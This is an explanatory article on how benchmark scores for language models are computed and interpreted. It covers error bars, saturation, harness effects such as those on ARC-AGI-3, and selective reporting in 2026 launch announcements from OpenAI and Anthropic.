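# Benchmark Results as Evidence of Capability and Predictability in Language Models

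## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Each task is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a model solves. Developers, the companies and groups that train models, publish scores when they release a new model, and buyers and researchers use them to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA chose narrowly specified problems, public data for building the systems, and test data that the builders had not seen. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated benchmarks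 as a common measurement tool that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

People usually draw broader conclusions from a benchmark score. When they read that model A got 84% on a mathematics test and model B got 79%, they conclude that A is better at mathematics and will do better work for them. How well the scores support those conclusions depends partly on how model A got its 84%.

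### From a prompt to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until an agreed marker ends the answer. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values give unlikely tokens a greater chance. With sampling, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

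Some benchmarks do not use sampling. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one now known as MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The correct answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps. The prompt begins with a line saying that the questions are about high school mathematics, followed by two other questions with their answers filled in. The daps question and its options come next, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The test software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, gave C the highest probability,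 so it scored 1 on this question. Any other letter would have scored 0.

Random guessing scores 25% on average on such a test. The largest GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, and the three smaller versions stayed near 25%. If we crudely assume that a model either can answer a question or picks at random among the four options, 43.9% means that it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing.

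A coding item is more complicated to run. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small, handwritten programming problems, to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. One prompt contains the first line of a Python function, `incr_list`, a short description (return the list with every element increased by 1) and two examples, such as 1, 2, 3 becoming 2, 3, 4. The model writes the rest of the function token by token, and the software stops it when it starts something new, such as another function. In the published example, Codex wrote a single line that adds 1 to each element of the list.

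To mark that line, the software runs the program in a sealed-off environment against unit tests, which are small checks that feed the function an input and compare its output with the correct one. Comparing the line with a reference solution would work poorly, because very different programs can do the same job. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the program must pass all of them.

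The grader is the part of the software that decides whether an answer is right or wrong. Some graders compare letters and others run unit tests, while some benchmarks use a second language model or a person. A pass therefore means that the grader accepted the answer, which may still be wrong. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to HumanEval, scores for a single attempt dropped by up to 19.3%.

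The harness is all the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, limits on attempts, and grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, divides it into two parts. The evaluation harness hands out tasks, records what happens and adds up the grades, while the agent harness lets a model act over many steps, such as opening files and running commands. The agent harness matters a good deal on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, where the model must repair the code without breaking tests that already passed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing the agent harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It makes more sense to attribute such a score to the model and harness together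 than to the model alone.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each item. The usual figure is pass@1, the share of items a model solves with one attempt each; pass@k counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval items that Codex solves in a single attempt with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of just these three items, pass@1 would be the average of those probabilities, about 36%. With 100 attempts, the model is practically certain to solve the first two and solves the third with probability 1 − 0.995^100, or 0.39, so pass@100 would be about 80%. On the full HumanEval, Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, but the higher score is useful only to someone who can identify a working program among the attempts.

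In practice nobody knows the true chances. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts per item, counted the c that passed, and estimated pass@k for the item as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked from the n, are all failures. For k = 1 the whole expression comes to c/n.

### How far chance can move a score

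Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 items. Another 500 items of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If the model gets a share p of the pool right, then a single right-or-wrong result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score:

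SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Comparing two models requires a further step because both scores have error. These calculations are simple, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for them, notes that the field has largely reported scores without error bars.

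The formula assumes independent items, and many benchmarks violate that. MGSM, for example, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this correlation with an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled. The formula is also unreliable for small benchmarks. A model that solves 30 items out of 30 gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its score has no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of calculation with fewer than a few hundred items.

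The size of the error bar also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If only these 500 items matter, the choice of items adds no error, and the formula above overstates the uncertainty. The remaining error comes from randomness in sampling the answers, which repeated runs average out. For the wider universe, the choice of items also adds error, which repeated runs don't reduce. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

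Chance error also limits how long a benchmark stays useful. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require that the top models' scores be both statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level observed. If the scores cluster for some other reason, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated. They rate 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, using an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with that gap's standard error.

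That count deserves some caution. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n. So 500 items count as about 22, and the standard error of an 80% score becomes 8.5 points instead of 1.8. Such a benchmark could rate as highly saturated even if the top five models' scores spread over seven points. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real item counts, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category, but the order from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the order is the more robust result. Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, or that the benchmark is too small or too shallow to show the differences that remain.

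### From a higher score to a better model

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a scheme from the theory of psychological testing in which a measurement supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, which someone has to state and defend. The claim that people most often draw from benchmarks requires five such assumptions.

*Observation.* Model A scores higher than model B on test T.

1. The two runs are comparable, and the gap exceeds what chance would produce.
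2. The items are sound: the questions are clear, the answer key is right, and the grader accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.
3. Neither model met the items or their solutions in training.
4. The items measure the capability that the test is named after.
5. That capability shows in real use.

*Conclusion.* A is more capable than B and will do better in use.

A may have had a calculator when it scored 84%, while B scored 79% without one. The answer key may be wrong on 30 of, say, 500 items, and B may have lost points for correct answers. A's training data may have included a web page with the solutions, in which case part of its 84% is recall. Every item may be a short word problem with a numerical answer, so the scores would be little evidence of skill at writing proofs, for example. A might also be the better mathematician and still do worse for an engineer whose questions are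 incomplete and whose relevant figures are somewhere in a spreadsheet. The two scores would be the same in all these cases, so evidence for or against each premise has to come from elsewhere.

Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Concluding that A got more of these items marked correct than B did, and not by luck, requires only comparable runs and a large enough gap, while concluding that A is better at mathematics requires every premise except the one about real use. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can be enough to invalidate the inference. For example, careful work on the answer key does not make up for leaked solutions.

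A premise can also fail only in part, and sometimes a more modest claim survives. In an example from computer vision, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore still useful for telling which model was better, though not for estimating the error rate on new images.

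### Two things "predictable" can mean

People also use benchmark results to judge how predictable language models are. "Predicting a model's results from its inputs" has two quite different meanings, because the inputs can be those used to train the model or those given to it in use.

Predictability from scale is how well someone can forecast a model's scores from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it, possibly before the model exists. Predictability from the input is how well someone can tell, before the model answers a particular prompt, whether it will succeed. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text across a broad collection, falls smoothly as developers scale up training. It also describes how performance on a specific task can change abruptly, and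 how hard it is to know in advance what a model will produce in reply to an open-ended input.

Codex illustrates both. Chen and colleagues found that as model size increased, loss fell smoothly and HumanEval pass rates rose smoothly, so a developer could have estimated the next larger model's score reasonably well. That estimate would not have helped with the item that Codex solves 17% of the time. Even someone who knows that figure can't be sure whether a given attempt will succeed.

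A model's overall score can be predictable from smaller models even when its results on individual items are not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a developer forecasts from smaller models that two new models, X and Y, will each solve 80% of a 500-item benchmark, and both do. X has an 80% chance of solving each item. Y always solves the 400 items that take fewer than four steps and always fails the other 100. Anyone who can count the steps in an item can predict whether Y will solve it, but the best prediction for X is an 80% chance on every item. If the developer had instead forecast 60% for Y, its overall score would have been a surprise, but its result on each item would still have been perfectly predictable.

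Real models fall between X and Y. NIST reports that a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, word problems about small tables and judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table problems were closer to Y, because they were more consistent on each question and differed more between questions, while results on the logic task were closer to X. Even when a model is consistent, predicting its success from the input requires recognising the hard questions beforehand. An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates a model's chance of success on an input before the model answers. *PredictaBoard* (2025) evaluates models and assessors in pairs, and a pair does well only if the model performs well and the assessor anticipates its failures.

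## What developers report when they announce a model

Most people first see a model's benchmark scores in the developer's own announcement, usually a blog post published on the day of release. The post opens with a few sentences about how good the model is. A table or chart further down has a row for each benchmark and columns for the new model, its predecessor and some rivals, with a dash where a score is missing. Footnotes give some of the test conditions, and the post quotes praise from customers who had early access. The developer gives more detail on testing and safety in a separate document, called a system card or model card.

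Announcements usually open by claiming more than the scores show. Strictly, a model is "state of the art" on a test if no other known model has a higher score on it at the time. Developers also use the phrase for whole fields, such as software engineering, though no set of tests covers a whole field.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company calls it the world's most intelligent model and describes it as state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The post has 40 rows of scores. Thirteen of them have no score for any other company's model, so at best they show an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. In the other 27, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. Here is one relevant test for each claim:

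| Claim | Test | What the model has to do | Astra | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0, offline part | Operate desktop software | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Browsing | BrowseComp | Find obscure facts online | 91.5% | 90.8% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Professional work | AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Software engineering | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Write code changes fit for a real project | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
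| Science | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.4% (Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) |
| Most intelligent | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Many kinds of task, combined in one index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

A ten-point lead on AutomationBench is considerable. OpenAI names no test to support calling Astra the "most intelligent" model. The closest measure in the tables is the index in the last row, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and three Claude models score higher on it than Astra. OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra leads in three of the six coding rows, one of which is an internal OpenAI test, and trails narrowly in the other three. The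 widest of those gaps is on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, where Astra scores 67.0 and Claude Opus 5 scores 68.1. These results support the weaker claim that Astra is about level with the best Claude models at coding.

Missing scores also matter when reading a results table. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer use model, but its table has no score for Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest rival on the general index, in any of the three computer-use rows. The OSWorld omission is reasonably justified, because Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. For BenchCAD, however, OpenAI included Claude scores from a modified version of the test and added a footnote. Three biomedical rows also lack Fable scores because, according to OpenAI, the Fable models refuse most of the questions.

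Some footnotes change how a result should be read. On a new set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly hit a 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using the higher score reduces Astra's lead from about 7 times to about 3.4 times. Each reported score is also the highest achieved at any "effort" setting, which controls how much computing a model spends on reasoning. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar environments, comes from OpenAI's own harness.

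### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced its next models about two months later, on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a single model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The announcement opens with more modest claims than OpenAI's, mentioning "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision" and listing feats such as a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts 15 lines of scores in the launch table, and one of the two new models leads in 13.

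Two tests support the coding claim. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable scored 69.9%, Astra 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%. The main evidence for long, unsupervised work is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance tasks, on which *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports a rise from 17.9% to 41.3%. Carbon beat Fable on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%. OpenAI had claimed the state of the art in professional work that September, citing 41.4% on AutomationBench as part of the evidence, so its lead lasted about two months.

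Fable's lead over Carbon on FrontierCode is less certain than the eight-point gap suggests. Franzen notes that Fable ran at the Xhigh effort setting and Carbon at Medium. At High, one setting below Xhigh, Fable scored only 45.3%. Carbon might have gained as much from more effort, but it might not have, since Fable did worse at Max, its most expensive setting, than at Xhigh.

Vonk points out that the numbers in the Fable column for cybersecurity and biology are from Mythos, which most customers can't use. Vonk also counts seven rows with a dash for Astra or Carbon. Some of these dashes may be there because Google had opened Carbon only to selected users at the time.

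The two launches are hard to compare. Franzen and Vonk name six of Anthropic's tests, and only AutomationBench appears under the same label in OpenAI's September tables. Both companies used FrontierCode, but OpenAI used version 1.1 and Anthropic used version 2.0. Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of the older version and 42.8% on the newer one. Someone who compared Fable's 49.1% on version 2.0 with the 53.3% in OpenAI's post would wrongly conclude that Astra was ahead.

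### How accurate the numbers are

Anyone with access to a model and a public benchmark can rerun the test. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer, and compared the developers' published scores with its own. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 71.5% and 71.7%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

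The check was too imprecise to catch small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to be significantly different. Pooling the models gives a somewhat more precise test. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch used a third party's. The other seven developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because Epoch's standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, which was the same for both sides. A one-point gap could come from chance, from slightly different prompts, or from developers reporting the best of a few runs.

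More recent figures agree even more closely. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives it 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at another. Each question on this test is worth half a point, so Astra's lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 95.3%, is one or two questions.

Other mismatches are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not among the eight, while 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model could score over 25% on FrontierMath. According to a report on BusinessGhana, Epoch later measured about 10% on the o3 that customers could use. The higher score had probably come from a version with more computing power. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so its numbers may all have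 been true, but the best-known one was for a version that customers could not buy.

GPQA Diamond is also among the easiest tests to reproduce. According to Epoch AI, public testing software varies in its prompts and default temperatures but produces similar scores on it. Agent benchmarks depend far more on the harness, so agreement on GPQA is little evidence that their scores would also agree. OpenAI's Astra post labels eight of its 40 rows "internal", and outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

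Rerunning the published tests can reveal a false score, but not a selective choice of accurate ones. Suppose that models P and Q are equally good and that each leads on 20 of 40 tests. P's developer publishes 13 of P's wins and two of its losses, and Q's developer does the same for Q. Every published score is correct, but each developer's table shows its own model leading on 13 of 15 tests, which gives the false impression that it is the better model.

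Fable 5.2 also led on 13 of 15 lines. A much better model would produce that result without any selection of tests, and nothing suggests that Anthropic hid losses, but the count alone can't show whether Anthropic selected favorable tests. Tests chosen by outsiders are more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* places the model first of 74 on the firm's Intelligence Index, with 65 points, and Franzen gives Carbon's score as 59. This ranking agrees with Anthropic's table, whereas the same index did not support calling Astra "most intelligent".

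To conclude from a whole table of higher scores that a model is better, readers must therefore also assume that the published tests are a fair sample of the tests the developer could have published.

### Which tests developers choose

Developers probably run many more tests than they announce, and outsiders rarely see the rest, but outsiders can study which benchmarks developers choose to announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) manually reviewed the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded every benchmark in each main announcement, merging minor scoring variants of the same test. At least one benchmark appeared in the announcements of 112 releases, and 231 different benchmarks appeared overall.

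Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow very limited comparison between models.

The 63.2% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If each of 11 developers reported the same 20 benchmarks plus three of its own, only one developer would report 33 of the 53 benchmarks, or 62%, yet 20 of the 23 rows in every table would be comparable. The frequency of the most popular benchmarks is better evidence that the overlap was small. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was the most common and appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

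Developers also put different labels on the same test. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, Alibaba under headings as vague as "text", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of the remaining releases may have given no label, since the dataset allows blanks. The reasoning label is defensible, because writing a program to solve a puzzle takes reasoning, but it becomes misleading if a reader takes a high "reasoning" score on programming puzzles as evidence about legal or medical reasoning.

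Benchmark authors increasingly work in industry. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. These percentages count authors, so one company paper with a very long author list can shift them. The comparison between years is also rough, because the sample includes only those older benchmarks that developers still cited in 2025. Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that then reported its own model's score on them. About half of those 36 dated from 2025, and OpenAI alone had cited ten of its own.

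The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether announcements used to overlap more. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, which may contain some of the missing scores, so two models whose announcements share no benchmark might still be comparable through their model cards. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the others reviewed the choices. These judgments could affect the findings about subjects and labels, but would barely affect the counts of how many developers used a test.

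Some of this is already out of date. In 2025, none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, but OpenAI's Astra post has six rows under "Alignment", although only one of them includes another company's models.

### Why the tests keep changing

Developers can have good reasons to replace a benchmark. The most obvious is saturation, as when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Developers also need new tests for new uses, because exam questions don't measure how well a model operates a spreadsheet. Benchmarks can also turn out to have flaws. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faulty items and leaked solutions, and it tested Astra on newly found vulnerabilities because exposure to older ones might have affected the results.

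Saturation could explain part of the pattern, since 71.9% of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data were at most about three years old. But developers often keep saturated tests. All six models in the Astra post's GPQA Diamond row score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and MMLU, from 2020, was still among the ten most popular benchmarks in 2025. The leading developers also reach a test's ceiling at about the same time, so saturation would explain why they all drop the test but not why they choose different replacements.

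New uses of language models explain the change in subject matter quite well. In the same data, all 12 benchmarks for strategic planning and 7 of the 13 for using software tools date from 2025, while new mathematics benchmarks fell from 14 in 2024 to 8 in 2025. Differences between products may explain some of the tests that only one company reports, but not why one company would label the same test differently in different releases.

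Known flaws seem to have the least influence on which benchmarks developers report. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after this estimate, compared with the roughly half expected if mentions had been spread evenly over the year from the test's release in January. Over a year later OpenAI still included it in the Astra post, which listed scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

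Baack and colleagues offer a different explanation, that developers use benchmarks in announcements mainly to tell a story of progress and put market position before scientific comparison. The labels and the single-company tests fit this explanation. But with hundreds of new benchmarks and nobody coordinating which ones to use, many would be used by only one developer anyway, and OpenAI did include five rows in which Astra trails. A stronger test would be whether developers drop a benchmark more often when their new model loses on it than when it wins, but that would require the scores the companies left out.

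### From scores to "AGI"

At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a claim that went beyond benchmark results. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he told journalists people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI does not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

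Whether the scores support Brockman depends on how AGI is defined. Baack and colleagues discuss a definition that has influenced several popular benchmarks, which sets "Expert AGI" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. As they point out, it doesn't specify which tasks to include or who counts as skilled. Two of the benchmarks that developers cite most for general knowledge, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, come from researchers who explicitly wanted to track progress towards this level. "Humanity's Last Exam", by contrast, warns that a high score on its test would not be enough to show AGI.

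On that definition, someone would have to test people as well as models, but the Astra tables compare models almost entirely with one another. The clearest comparison with people is on ARC-AGI-3, where Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of task, and a test of ordinary paid work would be more relevant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

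OpenAI also presented evidence that involves no benchmark. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Because the result is new, Astra can't have recalled it from a published answer. The result is better evidence of research ability in number theory than another point on a mathematics test would be, but it is hardly any evidence about whether Astra could keep a company's accounts.

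## When one model's higher score shows that it is better

A higher score shows that a model is better only if the two runs are comparable and the gap is larger than chance would produce. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 7.8%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the benchmark, ran Astra with two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Sol's 7.8% came from the same kind of harness as Astra's 62.7%.

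### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Official scores come from 55 unpublished games. The score for each finished level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number of actions, squared (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

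So 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra failed 37% of the games, because a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get about 63%. Astra's lower score probably reflects both extra actions and unfinished games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra succeeded with both harnesses in 167 combinations of game and effort setting. Six settings and 55 games make 330 combinations, so Astra probably left many games unfinished with the standard harness, at least at low effort.

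The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one turn to the next. Before each action, a reasoning model writes out reasoning that the user doesn't see. The standard harness keeps only what the model includes in its visible reply. Suppose that after 30 moves Astra works out that blue squares open doors only for a player who holds a key. If its reply gives just the next move, the next prompt won't contain that rule, and Astra has to infer it again from the record of past moves. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning available between turns. When the conversation grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

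OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after Sol's poor result. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

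The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores aren't comparable because Opus 5's came from the unpublished games, which are harder than the public ones. With the same official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

ARC Prize argues for a standard harness because the benchmark should measure the model, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. Its researchers hired people to build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another game it scored 0% both ways. A later custom harness, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues,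 2026), did even better on the public set. It had models write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan. The researchers also used another model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher result, which raised their score.

Retained reasoning and compaction are different, because OpenAI didn't develop them for these games. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every API user can turn them on. (An API is the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model.) He acknowledged that this would make conditions unequal between providers, but thought that acceptable if the settings and the cost were clear.

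The better score depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone building an agent on OpenAI's API can use both settings, so 99.9% is the relevant score, at least for tasks like these games. For comparing how well models perform with only their own notes, the relevant score is 62.7%. The standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can handicap one model more than another. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning.

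Astra is much better than Sol at these games on any reasonable reading of the scores. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With the adapter, Sol would probably score lower on the unpublished games than the 38.3% it got on the easier ones, and even 38.3% is about 60 points behind Astra.

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's results list gives 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Fable 5.2. The list's figures for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so Fable's is presumably an adapter score too. Fable therefore leads by about 11 points with the standard harness but trails by about two with the adapter. The adapter scores are now too close to the ceiling to separate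 the models well. The standard harness still separates them, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

Harnesses affect scores on benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-3. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through its own API than through the generic one, according to Epoch AI. The set of problems can also differ between evaluations. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

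Instructions are also part of the harness. On FrontierCode, the coding benchmark where Astra came within 0.2 points of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow the project's conventions and avoid needless test files. OpenAI adapted the message from a similar one in Codex and says it didn't optimise it for the test. But the benchmark rewards code that is fit for a real project, so the advice can only have helped. A 0.2-point difference is too small to interpret without knowing what instructions the Claude models received.

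### When a second model answers some of the questions

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, caused a different problem for testers. Software filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. The API refused them, and testers could either send them on to Opus 4.8 or count those items as failed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how different testers dealt with this.

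The testing company Vals AI published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The difference is about 75 questions, so Opus 4.8 supplied roughly 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

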